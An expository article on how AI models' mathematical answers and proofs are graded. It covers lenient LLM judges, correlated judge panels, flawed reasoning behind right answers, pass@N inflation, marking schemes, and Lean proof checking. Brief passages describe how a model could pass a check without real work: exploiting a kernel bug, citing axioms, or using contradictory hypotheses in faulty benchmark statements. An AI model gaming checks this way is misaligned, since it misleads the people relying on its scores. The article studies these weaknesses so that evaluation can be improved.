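That grader's trouble with stronger models supports a third explanation, that judges become lenient when they are weaker than the model they judge, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to see. The evidence is weaker for judges that do have an answer key. Omni-Judge was clearly less able than the models it graded, yet it both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and it mostly lowered their scores. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers.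 On their hard set, Qwen3-4B was right 72.4% of the time and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B only 62.4%. But Qwen2.5-72B was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined that set, which put it at a disadvantage there, and it did slightly better than Qwen3-4B on the ordinary set.

Comparing two answers is usually easier than finding one, so a judge with an answer key does not need to be as good at mathematics as the model it grades. CompassVerifier's smallest version beat GPT-4.1 by nearly ten points at judging mathematical answers, although it is surely worse at solving the problems. Its advantage came from being trained to compare answers. Mathematical ability matters more when it takes some mathematics to show that two answers are equivalent, as with the sum at the start of this section.

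### Panels of judges

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If they err independently, the majority accepts only 2.8% of wrong answers, but if they always err on the same answers, it still accepts 10% and the extra judges don't help.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

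For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they erred on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. Nine judges count as nine votes if there is no correlation and as one if the correlation is perfect. The measured average was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges counted as 1.96. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

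The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. When the judges all gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, or using other established ways of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

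On two further sets of language problems, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel can still beat its average member, so it is useful to someone who does not know which judge is best.

None of these tasks was mathematical. People often disagree about what a sentence implies, and some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose. Judges comparing an answer with a key have a more definite task, so their errors may be less correlated. But if their prompt doesn't mention completeness, they may all accept an answer that is missing a solution, and a vote among them won't reveal the error.

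## Grading the reasoning and not only the answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues asked several strong models how many ordered pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The correct answer is 1. Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some alternatives without success, and declared that there were no others. Even a judge that is good at mathematics will accept this response if it compares only final answers, because the answer matches the key.

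A valid solution here also has to rule out every other pair. One way is to use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and these bounds multiply to 32ab. The equation can hold only if the two terms inside each bracket are equal, so a = 1/2 and b = 1.

### How flawed solutions reach right answers

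Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators read solutions with right answers step by step. The annotators looked for four kinds of error, and the paper gives an example of each:

- Jump in reasoning. On an AIME problem about subsets, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote seven headed steps about deriving and simplifying a formula, but never wrote the formula down. It then gave the correct answer, 245.
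- Logical error. A problem asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct assumed that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives 17. It checked that this quadratic is allowed, but not that every other one gives 17 or less.
- Calculation error. The same model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.31758 when it is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
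- Conceptual error. A problem asked for the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. The model misread how many 24s the tower contains, but the last digit is 6 in both cases.

These flaws differ greatly in severity. Correcting the sum of cube roots leaves the rest of that argument intact. The solution to the quadratic problem needs one more line of algebra. If f is the quadratic, then a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2), so |a| ≤ 8. Similarly, |b| ≤ 8 and |c| ≤ 1, which proves that 17 is the maximum. The subset solution contains no argument to repair.

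Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, label errors in proofs as fatal or recoverable. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, while a recoverable error is a local slip that a small correction or extra justification would fix. Their experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because models often make a trivial slip before the mistake that ruins the proof.

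### Whether a flawed solution is a false positive

All four examples are true positives if the grader checks only the final answer. Many researchers still call them false positives, because people treat a benchmark score as a measure of reasoning, and a model can get the right answer without reasoning.

A model can reach a correct answer without valid reasoning by remembering it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by making Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on final answers, reply with an answer and no working. They then checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies. It was there for 83% of the problems on which the model had earlier produced a "miracle step", a sudden correct result with no derivation, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The difference suggests that the model had memorised some of the answers, although Yuan and colleagues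 note that it shows only a correlation. A short answer can also be easy to guess, especially with 64 attempts.

However, there is no obvious reason to mark down the working when a benchmark problem requires only a number. The written solution may also be a poor record of how the model found the answer. Reasoning models usually write long private working before a shorter solution for the reader. Wang and colleagues examined 69 correct answers from one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and found two in which the final solution contained a mistake but the earlier working was correct. Many of the other final solutions left out so much detail that the annotators had trouble checking them.

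Both positions are reasonable, but if a paper claims that the model can solve such problems, not just find the right answers, then every right answer reached through a fatal error is a false positive for that claim. Recoverable errors are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer, yet their own calculation example looks like such an error. Yuan and colleagues count these errors as a separate category, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

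### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

Wang and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, which is the accepted-error share when a correct solution must have valid reasoning. They measured it for general-purpose Llama models and for Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics, on 90 problems from the AIME and 100 each from MATH-500 and Omni-MATH. On the AIME, the general models had much higher rates than the specialised ones. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which made more reasoning jumps and logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark.

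These differences can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 25 AIME problems right (27.8%) when a separate scoring model picked the best of 256 attempts, and 4 of those right answers (16.0%) had flawed solutions. Another model of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, got 27 right (30.0%), 7 of them (25.9%) with flawed solutions. The model with the higher score therefore had fewer valid solutions, 20 compared with 21. Both this one-problem difference and the two-problem lead in the official score are far too small to show which model is better.

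Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed solutions, but less often. Yuan and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model answered correctly only through flawed solutions, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The solutions were flawed for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Yuan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce flawed solutions, so the rates should be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

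The best evidence on an ordinary benchmark comes from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They asked models for full proofs on 112 problems from MathArena, kept the solutions with right answers, and had former olympiad contestants judge the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30, because only 59.5% of o3's right answers came with a valid proof.

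### Why pass@N suffers most

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer. Researchers use it to estimate what a model could achieve if someone could pick out its best attempt. Flawed solutions inflate this score especially easily, because a single attempt that reaches the right answer by luck makes the problem count as solved.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The model solves 50 of them validly on 80% of its attempts. It cannot solve the other 50, but it reaches the right answer by luck on 2% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, it scores 41% on average, and about one of those 41 right answers rests on flawed reasoning. If one right answer among several attempts is enough, it scores about 86% with 64 attempts per problem and almost 100% with 256. About half of that last score is luck, because the model still has valid solutions to only 50 problems.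 After the first few attempts, nearly all the gains come from lucky answers to problems the model cannot solve.

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Measurements show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N, where a scoring model picks one attempt for grading. Pass@N was far ahead when a program graded the answers, but its lead was much smaller when people graded the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues plotted their small model's pass@N on the 2024 AIME, with and without a check of the reasoning. The score without the check kept climbing, while the checked score levelled off at around 64 attempts and was 26.7% at 1,024.

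Even that checked score may be too high. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find flawed solutions and compared its verdicts with human labels. It was strict overall, rejecting 93 of 555 valid solutions, but it still accepted 9 of 304 flawed ones, or 3%. Wrongly accepted solutions accumulate over many attempts. In the example above, a judge that accepted 3% of the lucky solutions would count nearly half of the 50 impossible problems as solved after 1,024 attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the same argument about code, where drawing more samples does not make a test less likely to pass a faulty program.

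### One judge or several

Checking the reasoning by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, automated it for IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities. Each problem asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so it has a short answer as well as a derivation. The short answer is easy to guess on the relation problems, where always choosing the most common option gets 26% right.

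Sheng and colleagues began with a single general judge prompted to assess both the answer and the soundness of every step. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They replaced it with five narrower judges, and a solution has to pass all five. One checks the final answer, and the others each look for one kind of flaw: a general claim drawn from a few examples, a logical gap, a rounded number used where the argument needs an exact one, or an arithmetic mistake.

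All the narrow judges except the arithmetic one did much better on the same solutions. The published precision and recall imply that the judge for logical gaps accepted about 5% of the solutions with such gaps, and the judge for examples accepted about 14% of those it should have rejected. The arithmetic judge, which turns calculations into Python code and runs them, seems to have accepted 22 of 32 solutions with arithmetic mistakes, or 69%. In the main test it found mistakes in only 6.8% of solutions. If it missed as many there, the true figure would be about 16%.

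Across 29 models, the average score fell from 43.0% for final answers to 5.0% for solutions that passed every judge. o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%, and o3 fell from 37.0% to 21.0%. This means 57% of o3's right answers passed, close to the 59.5% that human judges found in the Open Proof Corpus. The standard is severe, since one inappropriate decimal is enough to fail a solution, but the prompt asked for rigorous steps.

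Having separate judges each check for one kind of flaw probably helps because a narrow question is harder to answer from a general impression. It also shows why a solution failed. But the judges check only for flaws that someone thought to list. If the list covers gaps and arithmetic mistakes, for example, a solution that misapplies a theorem might pass every check.

### Marking schemes and the 0-to-7 scale

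Many problems have no short answer. If the task is to prove a statement, every response reaches the same conclusion, so the grader cannot compare final answers and must judge the argument. Olympiad examiners do this using a reference solution, which is a complete proof that shows one way to solve the problem, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. Most olympiads award each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7.

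Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) reproduce a grading scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. The problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. A proof that stops after the second of these four steps can score at most 3, and one that only names relevant theorems scores 0. The scheme comes from ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts who graded the proofs used the schemes as guides and gave credit for valid alternative methods.

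The points do not measure how much of the proof is finished. On the simplified scale of Luong and colleagues, the next mark below 6 is 1, for a solution that is mostly wrong but contains some relevant results. This gap makes 6 a natural pass mark. They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades, for testing judges. They built a proof judge too, but used human grades for their main results because they did not consider current judges a perfect substitute.

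### A gap that fluent writing hides

Here is a short attempt to prove that, of all the triangles inscribed in a given circle, the equilateral triangle has the greatest area:

> Let ABC be the inscribed triangle of greatest area. Suppose two of its sides, say AB and AC, have different lengths. Keep B and C fixed, and move A to the midpoint of its arc. The height above BC increases, so the area increases. This contradicts the choice of ABC, so all three sides are equal, and the equilateral triangle has the greatest area.

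The statement is true, the writing is clear, and the sliding step is correct. But the first sentence assumes that a triangle of greatest area exists. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that no other triangle can be the greatest. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the greatest positive whole number. Let n be the greatest positive whole number. If n were more than 1, then n² would be greater than n, a contradiction, so n = 1.

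A judge that reads the proof looking for a false statement will not find one, because the fault is an omission. A marking scheme turns the omission into something to look for:

| Required step | Points | This proof |
|---|---|---|
| With B and C fixed, moving A to the midpoint of its arc increases the area | 2 | 2 |
| Any inscribed triangle that is not equilateral can therefore be improved | 1 | 1 |
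| A triangle of greatest area exists, or a direct comparison makes this unnecessary | 3 | 0 |
| The equilateral triangle is therefore the greatest | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

The judge has to point to the sentence that earns the 3 points, and no such sentence exists. The alternative in that row allows credit for other methods, such as a proof that bounds the area of every triangle by a formula.

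An examiner might object that this scheme is too harsh. The area changes continuously as the three points move around the circle, so a standard theorem guarantees a maximum, and one extra sentence saying so would complete the proof. By that reasoning, the proof should lose only one point for the omission and pass with a 6. Either policy is defensible, but the scheme has to specify one before grading begins, or different graders will apply different policies.

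### How lenient judges are with proofs

Ma and colleagues used ProofBench to test how much these documents help a judge model. Six models graded proofs in four conditions. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above (+) or below (−) the experts', in points out of 7.

| Judge | No documents | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
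| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |
| Average | +1.70 | +1.31 | +0.22 | +0.71 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, every judge was lenient, by 1.7 points on average. A reference solution reduced this leniency only a little, while a marking scheme removed most of it. Part of the scheme's benefit may come from the test's design, since the experts had used the same schemes. All six judges were more generous with both the scheme and the reference solution than with the scheme alone, perhaps because a proof that resembles the reference looks more convincing than it should.

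A judge can also be inaccurate even when its average error is near zero. With both documents, o3 was still off by almost a point on a typical proof, but the scores that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. Taking the mean or median of scores from repeated runs helped slightly. The best judge Ma and colleagues built this way had a typical error of 0.93 points.

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that 13 human judges marked as correct or incorrect. When Dekoninck and colleagues showed eight judge models the reference solution, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and they considered the gains too small to be significant. This is consistent with ProofBench, where a reference solution alone also did little for most judges. Marking schemes made the main difference in ProofBench, and the Open Proof Corpus experiment did not include them.

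GPT-5 got 89.3% of its verdicts right in that test without a reference solution, close to the 90.4% agreement between two humans. Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-4.1 got 61.4% right on a set in which 64% of the proofs were wrong, so it would have done better by rejecting every proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate when grading their own proofs (76.9% for o3), so having a model grade its own work is a poor idea.

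University mathematics is harder for judges. Gonzalez and colleagues, whose QEDBench contains 272 university-level problems, had 48 experts score proofs from five models and compared their scores with those of seven judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, some judges' average scores were higher than the experts', by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. A gap of 0.36 is equivalent to about 2.5 points out of 7. The judges had detailed rubrics refined by experts, so a written standard does not always prevent leniency.

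Kong and colleagues give the clearest picture of newer judges. They had experts label 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the judge's explanation agreed well enough with the experts' account of what was wrong.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
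|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of invalid proofs, even though it ranked second of the eleven models at writing undergraduate proofs. The judges that caught more errors also rejected more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55.1%, so some of its verdicts were correct without sound reasoning, like a right answer reached through flawed steps.

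These rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed and left out those that were easy to judge. That selection makes the benchmark a good test of judges, but its rates are a poor estimate of how much an ordinary score is inflated.

### When cheap judges are enough

Judging a proof is easier when the judge has a reference solution and only has to decide whether the proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three inexpensive open models with two leading ones on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with a pass mark of 6. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of the proofs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Grading all 200 cost $0.32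 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Grayzel's results for the cheap models on all 1,000 proofs better show how lenient those models are. The humans passed 34.1% of these proofs. The false-positive rates and pass rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

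| Grader | Recall | False-positive rate | Accepted-error share | Proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 18.2% | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| Majority of the three | 91.2% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 41.8% |
| All three must pass it | 77.7% | 6.8% | 14.5% | 31.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives almost exactly the right overall score on this set because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happen to balance. Nearly one in five of the proofs it passes should have failed. Requiring all three judges to agree lowers the false-positive rate to 6.8%, but about one in seven accepted proofs is still wrong by the human grades.

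The same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 61.3% of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. The reference solution probably explains some of the difference, since it lets the judge compare the proof with a correct one. But the AdvancedMathBench proofs were also more advanced and deliberately hard to judge, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the reference. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than leading ones, and limits the conclusion to olympiad-style problems with a reference. When proofs were scored on the full scale, the leading models' rankings were still closer to the humans' than the cheap models' were.

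### Where experts disagree

All these error rates are measured against human grades, which can be wrong too. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that human graders also tend to be lenient.

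*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence of this from IMO-GradingBench. Its method checks a proof several times, in progressively smaller pieces, and rejects it if any check finds an error. The researchers reviewed cases in which the method had rejected a proof that human graders gave full marks. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 8 of the 10 rejections reviewed had identified a critical error that the graders had missed. With GPT-5, 9 of 20 had done so, another 9 concerned minor errors, and 2 were nonsense. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The researchers were assessing their own method and looked at only a few cases. But if they are right, testing judges against the human grades makes strong judges look too strict and fails to penalise lenient ones that miss the same errors as the graders.

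Experts agree less about reasoning than about answers. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, compared 144 pairs of human judgements on 18 questions. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. They sometimes disagreed because one grader did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied to the problem.

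Experts sometimes understand a proof and still cannot settle on a verdict. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. For its second round, in June 2026, the organisers paid specialists to grade solutions to ten problems and brought them together at Harvard for two days. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got "six or seven" of the ten right. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro on its own got four or five.

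The scores are ranges because some solutions were borderline. The graders considered a proof basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which mathematics journals call "accept with minor revisions". With only ten problems, each borderline solution can change the score by ten percentage points. Reporting a range is more honest than forcing a verdict, but if a benchmark needs a single score, its designers have to decide in advance how large a gap a proof can have and still count as correct.

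## Formal proof checking and what it leaves unchecked

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

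### How Lean checks a proof

On paper, the proof that every multiple of 4 is even takes one line: 4k = 2 × 2k. In Lean, the proof has to supply the number 2k and derive that equation from rules such as the associative law of multiplication.

Hardly anyone writes out all these steps. The author, whether a person or an AI model, writes short commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble them into a complete record. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the record against the rules of logic. Even if a tactic has bugs or the author doesn't understand the problem, the kernel should reject any record that contains an invalid step.

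Formal proof checking nearly eliminates false positives caused by invalid reasoning. The flawed triangle proof in the previous section assumed that a triangle of greatest area exists. A Lean version would fail at that step until someone proved that such a triangle exists.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

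De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that a second kernel is still worth using because the false proof needed two different bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean now ships with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Its creator, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Badly translated problems are a much bigger concern for benchmark scores.

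### Statements that do not mean what the problem meant

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which someone has to translate into Lean from the original problem. If the translation is wrong, a valid formal proof may not solve the original problem. Accepting it is then a false positive, even though the kernel checked the proof correctly.

Translation errors are easy to make. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a faulty Lean version that allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles because Lean only requires a statement to be well formed.

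Other faulty statements are far too easy to prove. Here is a Lean theorem with its complete proof:

```
theorem anything (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : x = 1000 := by omega
```

The theorem states that if a whole number x is both negative and positive, then x = 1000. The last word, `omega`, is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. The two hypotheses contradict each other, because together they imply that 0 is less than 0. An if-then statement is false only if its hypotheses can hold while its conclusion fails, and these hypotheses can never both hold. The theorem would be just as provable if its conclusion were x = 1001 or any unsolved conjecture.

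Contradictions in real benchmarks are harder to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b, which repeats every N letters and no sooner. For "no sooner", the Lean version required that the word not match itself when shifted by any number of letters smaller than N. That includes zero, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters. A model could therefore derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and use it to prove the conclusion without doing any combinatorics. The hypothesis should have covered only the numbers between 0 and N.

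A library convention can also change the meaning of a statement that looks right. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero. This causes no contradiction, because the library's rules for cancelling a denominator require it to be nonzero. But it changes which statements are true:

| Statement about real numbers | On paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
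| Some x satisfies 1/x = 0 | False | True, because 1/0 = 0 |
| Every x for which x/x is defined satisfies x/x = 1 | True | False if the translation omits "x is not zero", because 0/0 = 0 |

Subtraction can cause a similar error. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so the second set contains every number in the first, and also 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b = 1 gives 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 2. The second set now starts 5, 10, 17 and lacks 2, which is in the first set. This makes the formal statement false, so no model can prove it.

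The formal theorem may also differ from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of 290 Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but a reader who sees only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily assume so.

### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for warning signs, such as a division whose denominator they cannot prove is nonzero. Across 13 versions of the benchmarks, the programs flagged 4,833 warning signs. For 398 of them, the researchers had mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction between the hypotheses.

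Neither number is an error rate. The 13 versions contain 10,318 problems in total, but seven are versions of miniF2F, so the same fault can count several times. Most findings are only warnings. The researchers checked 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be genuine. Half of the 398 proven faults come from 199 axioms in ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a model can cite it even if proving it was part of the task.

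Some faults raise scores and others lower them. The table assumes that a model earns the point only by proving the statement.

| Fault | Example from the audit | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | A word that does not repeat after zero letters | Inflates |
| Axioms in the problem file | ProverBench | Inflates |
| Missing part | An olympiad problem without "determine when equality occurs" | Inflates |
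| Missing hypothesis | 997 points in a plane, not required to be different | Deflates, because the statement is false |
| Wrong number type | Natural-number subtraction in FormalMath | Deflates, because the statement is false |

Missing hypotheses generally make a problem harder, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say they usually make it easier. A theorem with fewer hypotheses covers more cases, so it is at best as easy to prove as the original, and it may be false. Leaving out a condition on the thing the model has to find does make a problem easier. For example, one exercise asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p. Its Lean version does not require p to be prime, so p = 1 works trivially.

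The researchers tested how faulty statements lower scores on 20 problems with proven faults. Two small proving models solved none of the faulty versions. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Correcting ProofNet instead lowered pass rates, which suggests that many of its faulty statements had been too easy.

Automatic searches miss many faults. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet statements, found that 104 were mathematically false and another 100 did not match the original problem, so 56% were faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs found proven faults in only five places in the original ProofNet, although the two audits may have used different versions. If 104 of the 367 statements are false, a perfect prover can score at most 72%.

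### Translating ordinary answers into Lean

A grader can also use Lean to check solutions written in ordinary language. In *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three small models. The first solves the problem as a chain of short lemmas, each with explicit premises and one conclusion. The second translates the lemmas into Lean, and the third tries to prove them. Scripts then check that the lemmas lead to the required result. The grader accepts the solution only if every stage succeeds.

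On MATH-500, 94.2% of the solutions the pipeline accepted were correct and well explained. Precision by this measure was 98.4% on 150 problems chosen to suit the method, but only 82.2% on ten very easy ones. Lean's tactics can prove the easy problems without help, so the pipeline may accept a solution even when it is muddled. Recall on the 150 problems was 60.9%, so the pipeline rejected about two in five good solutions, often over small steps that a human reader would have accepted.

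In an early test on 200 solutions, a Qwen model acting as judge accepted all 50 good ones and 85 of the 150 bad ones. The pipeline accepted 43 of the good ones and none of the bad ones. This test left out the very easy problems that cause most of the pipeline's false positives.

Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of 84.5% for another pipeline that translates answers into Lean before proving them. Rule-based graders often exceed 99%, so adding a proof assistant does not necessarily make a grader stricter, although precision figures from different sets of responses are hard to compare.

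Translation errors can systematically make grading more lenient. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), which helps students check their proofs, experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the translator silently corrected a student's small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise. Proving the corrected step does not verify the step the student wrote.

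Trying several answers can catch bad translations. If a problem has only one answer, but Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. This test can detect contradictory hypotheses because they make every answer provable. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied it to 626 problems and flagged 1.8% of those translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller open models produced more faulty statements. The test can miss a fault if the prover fails to find a second proof, so 1.8% is a minimum.

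### FrontierMath Erdős

If a benchmark starts from formal statements, experts can check each translation once, before any model attempts the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

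Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed those translations. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that errors may remain and says it is seeking further expert review.

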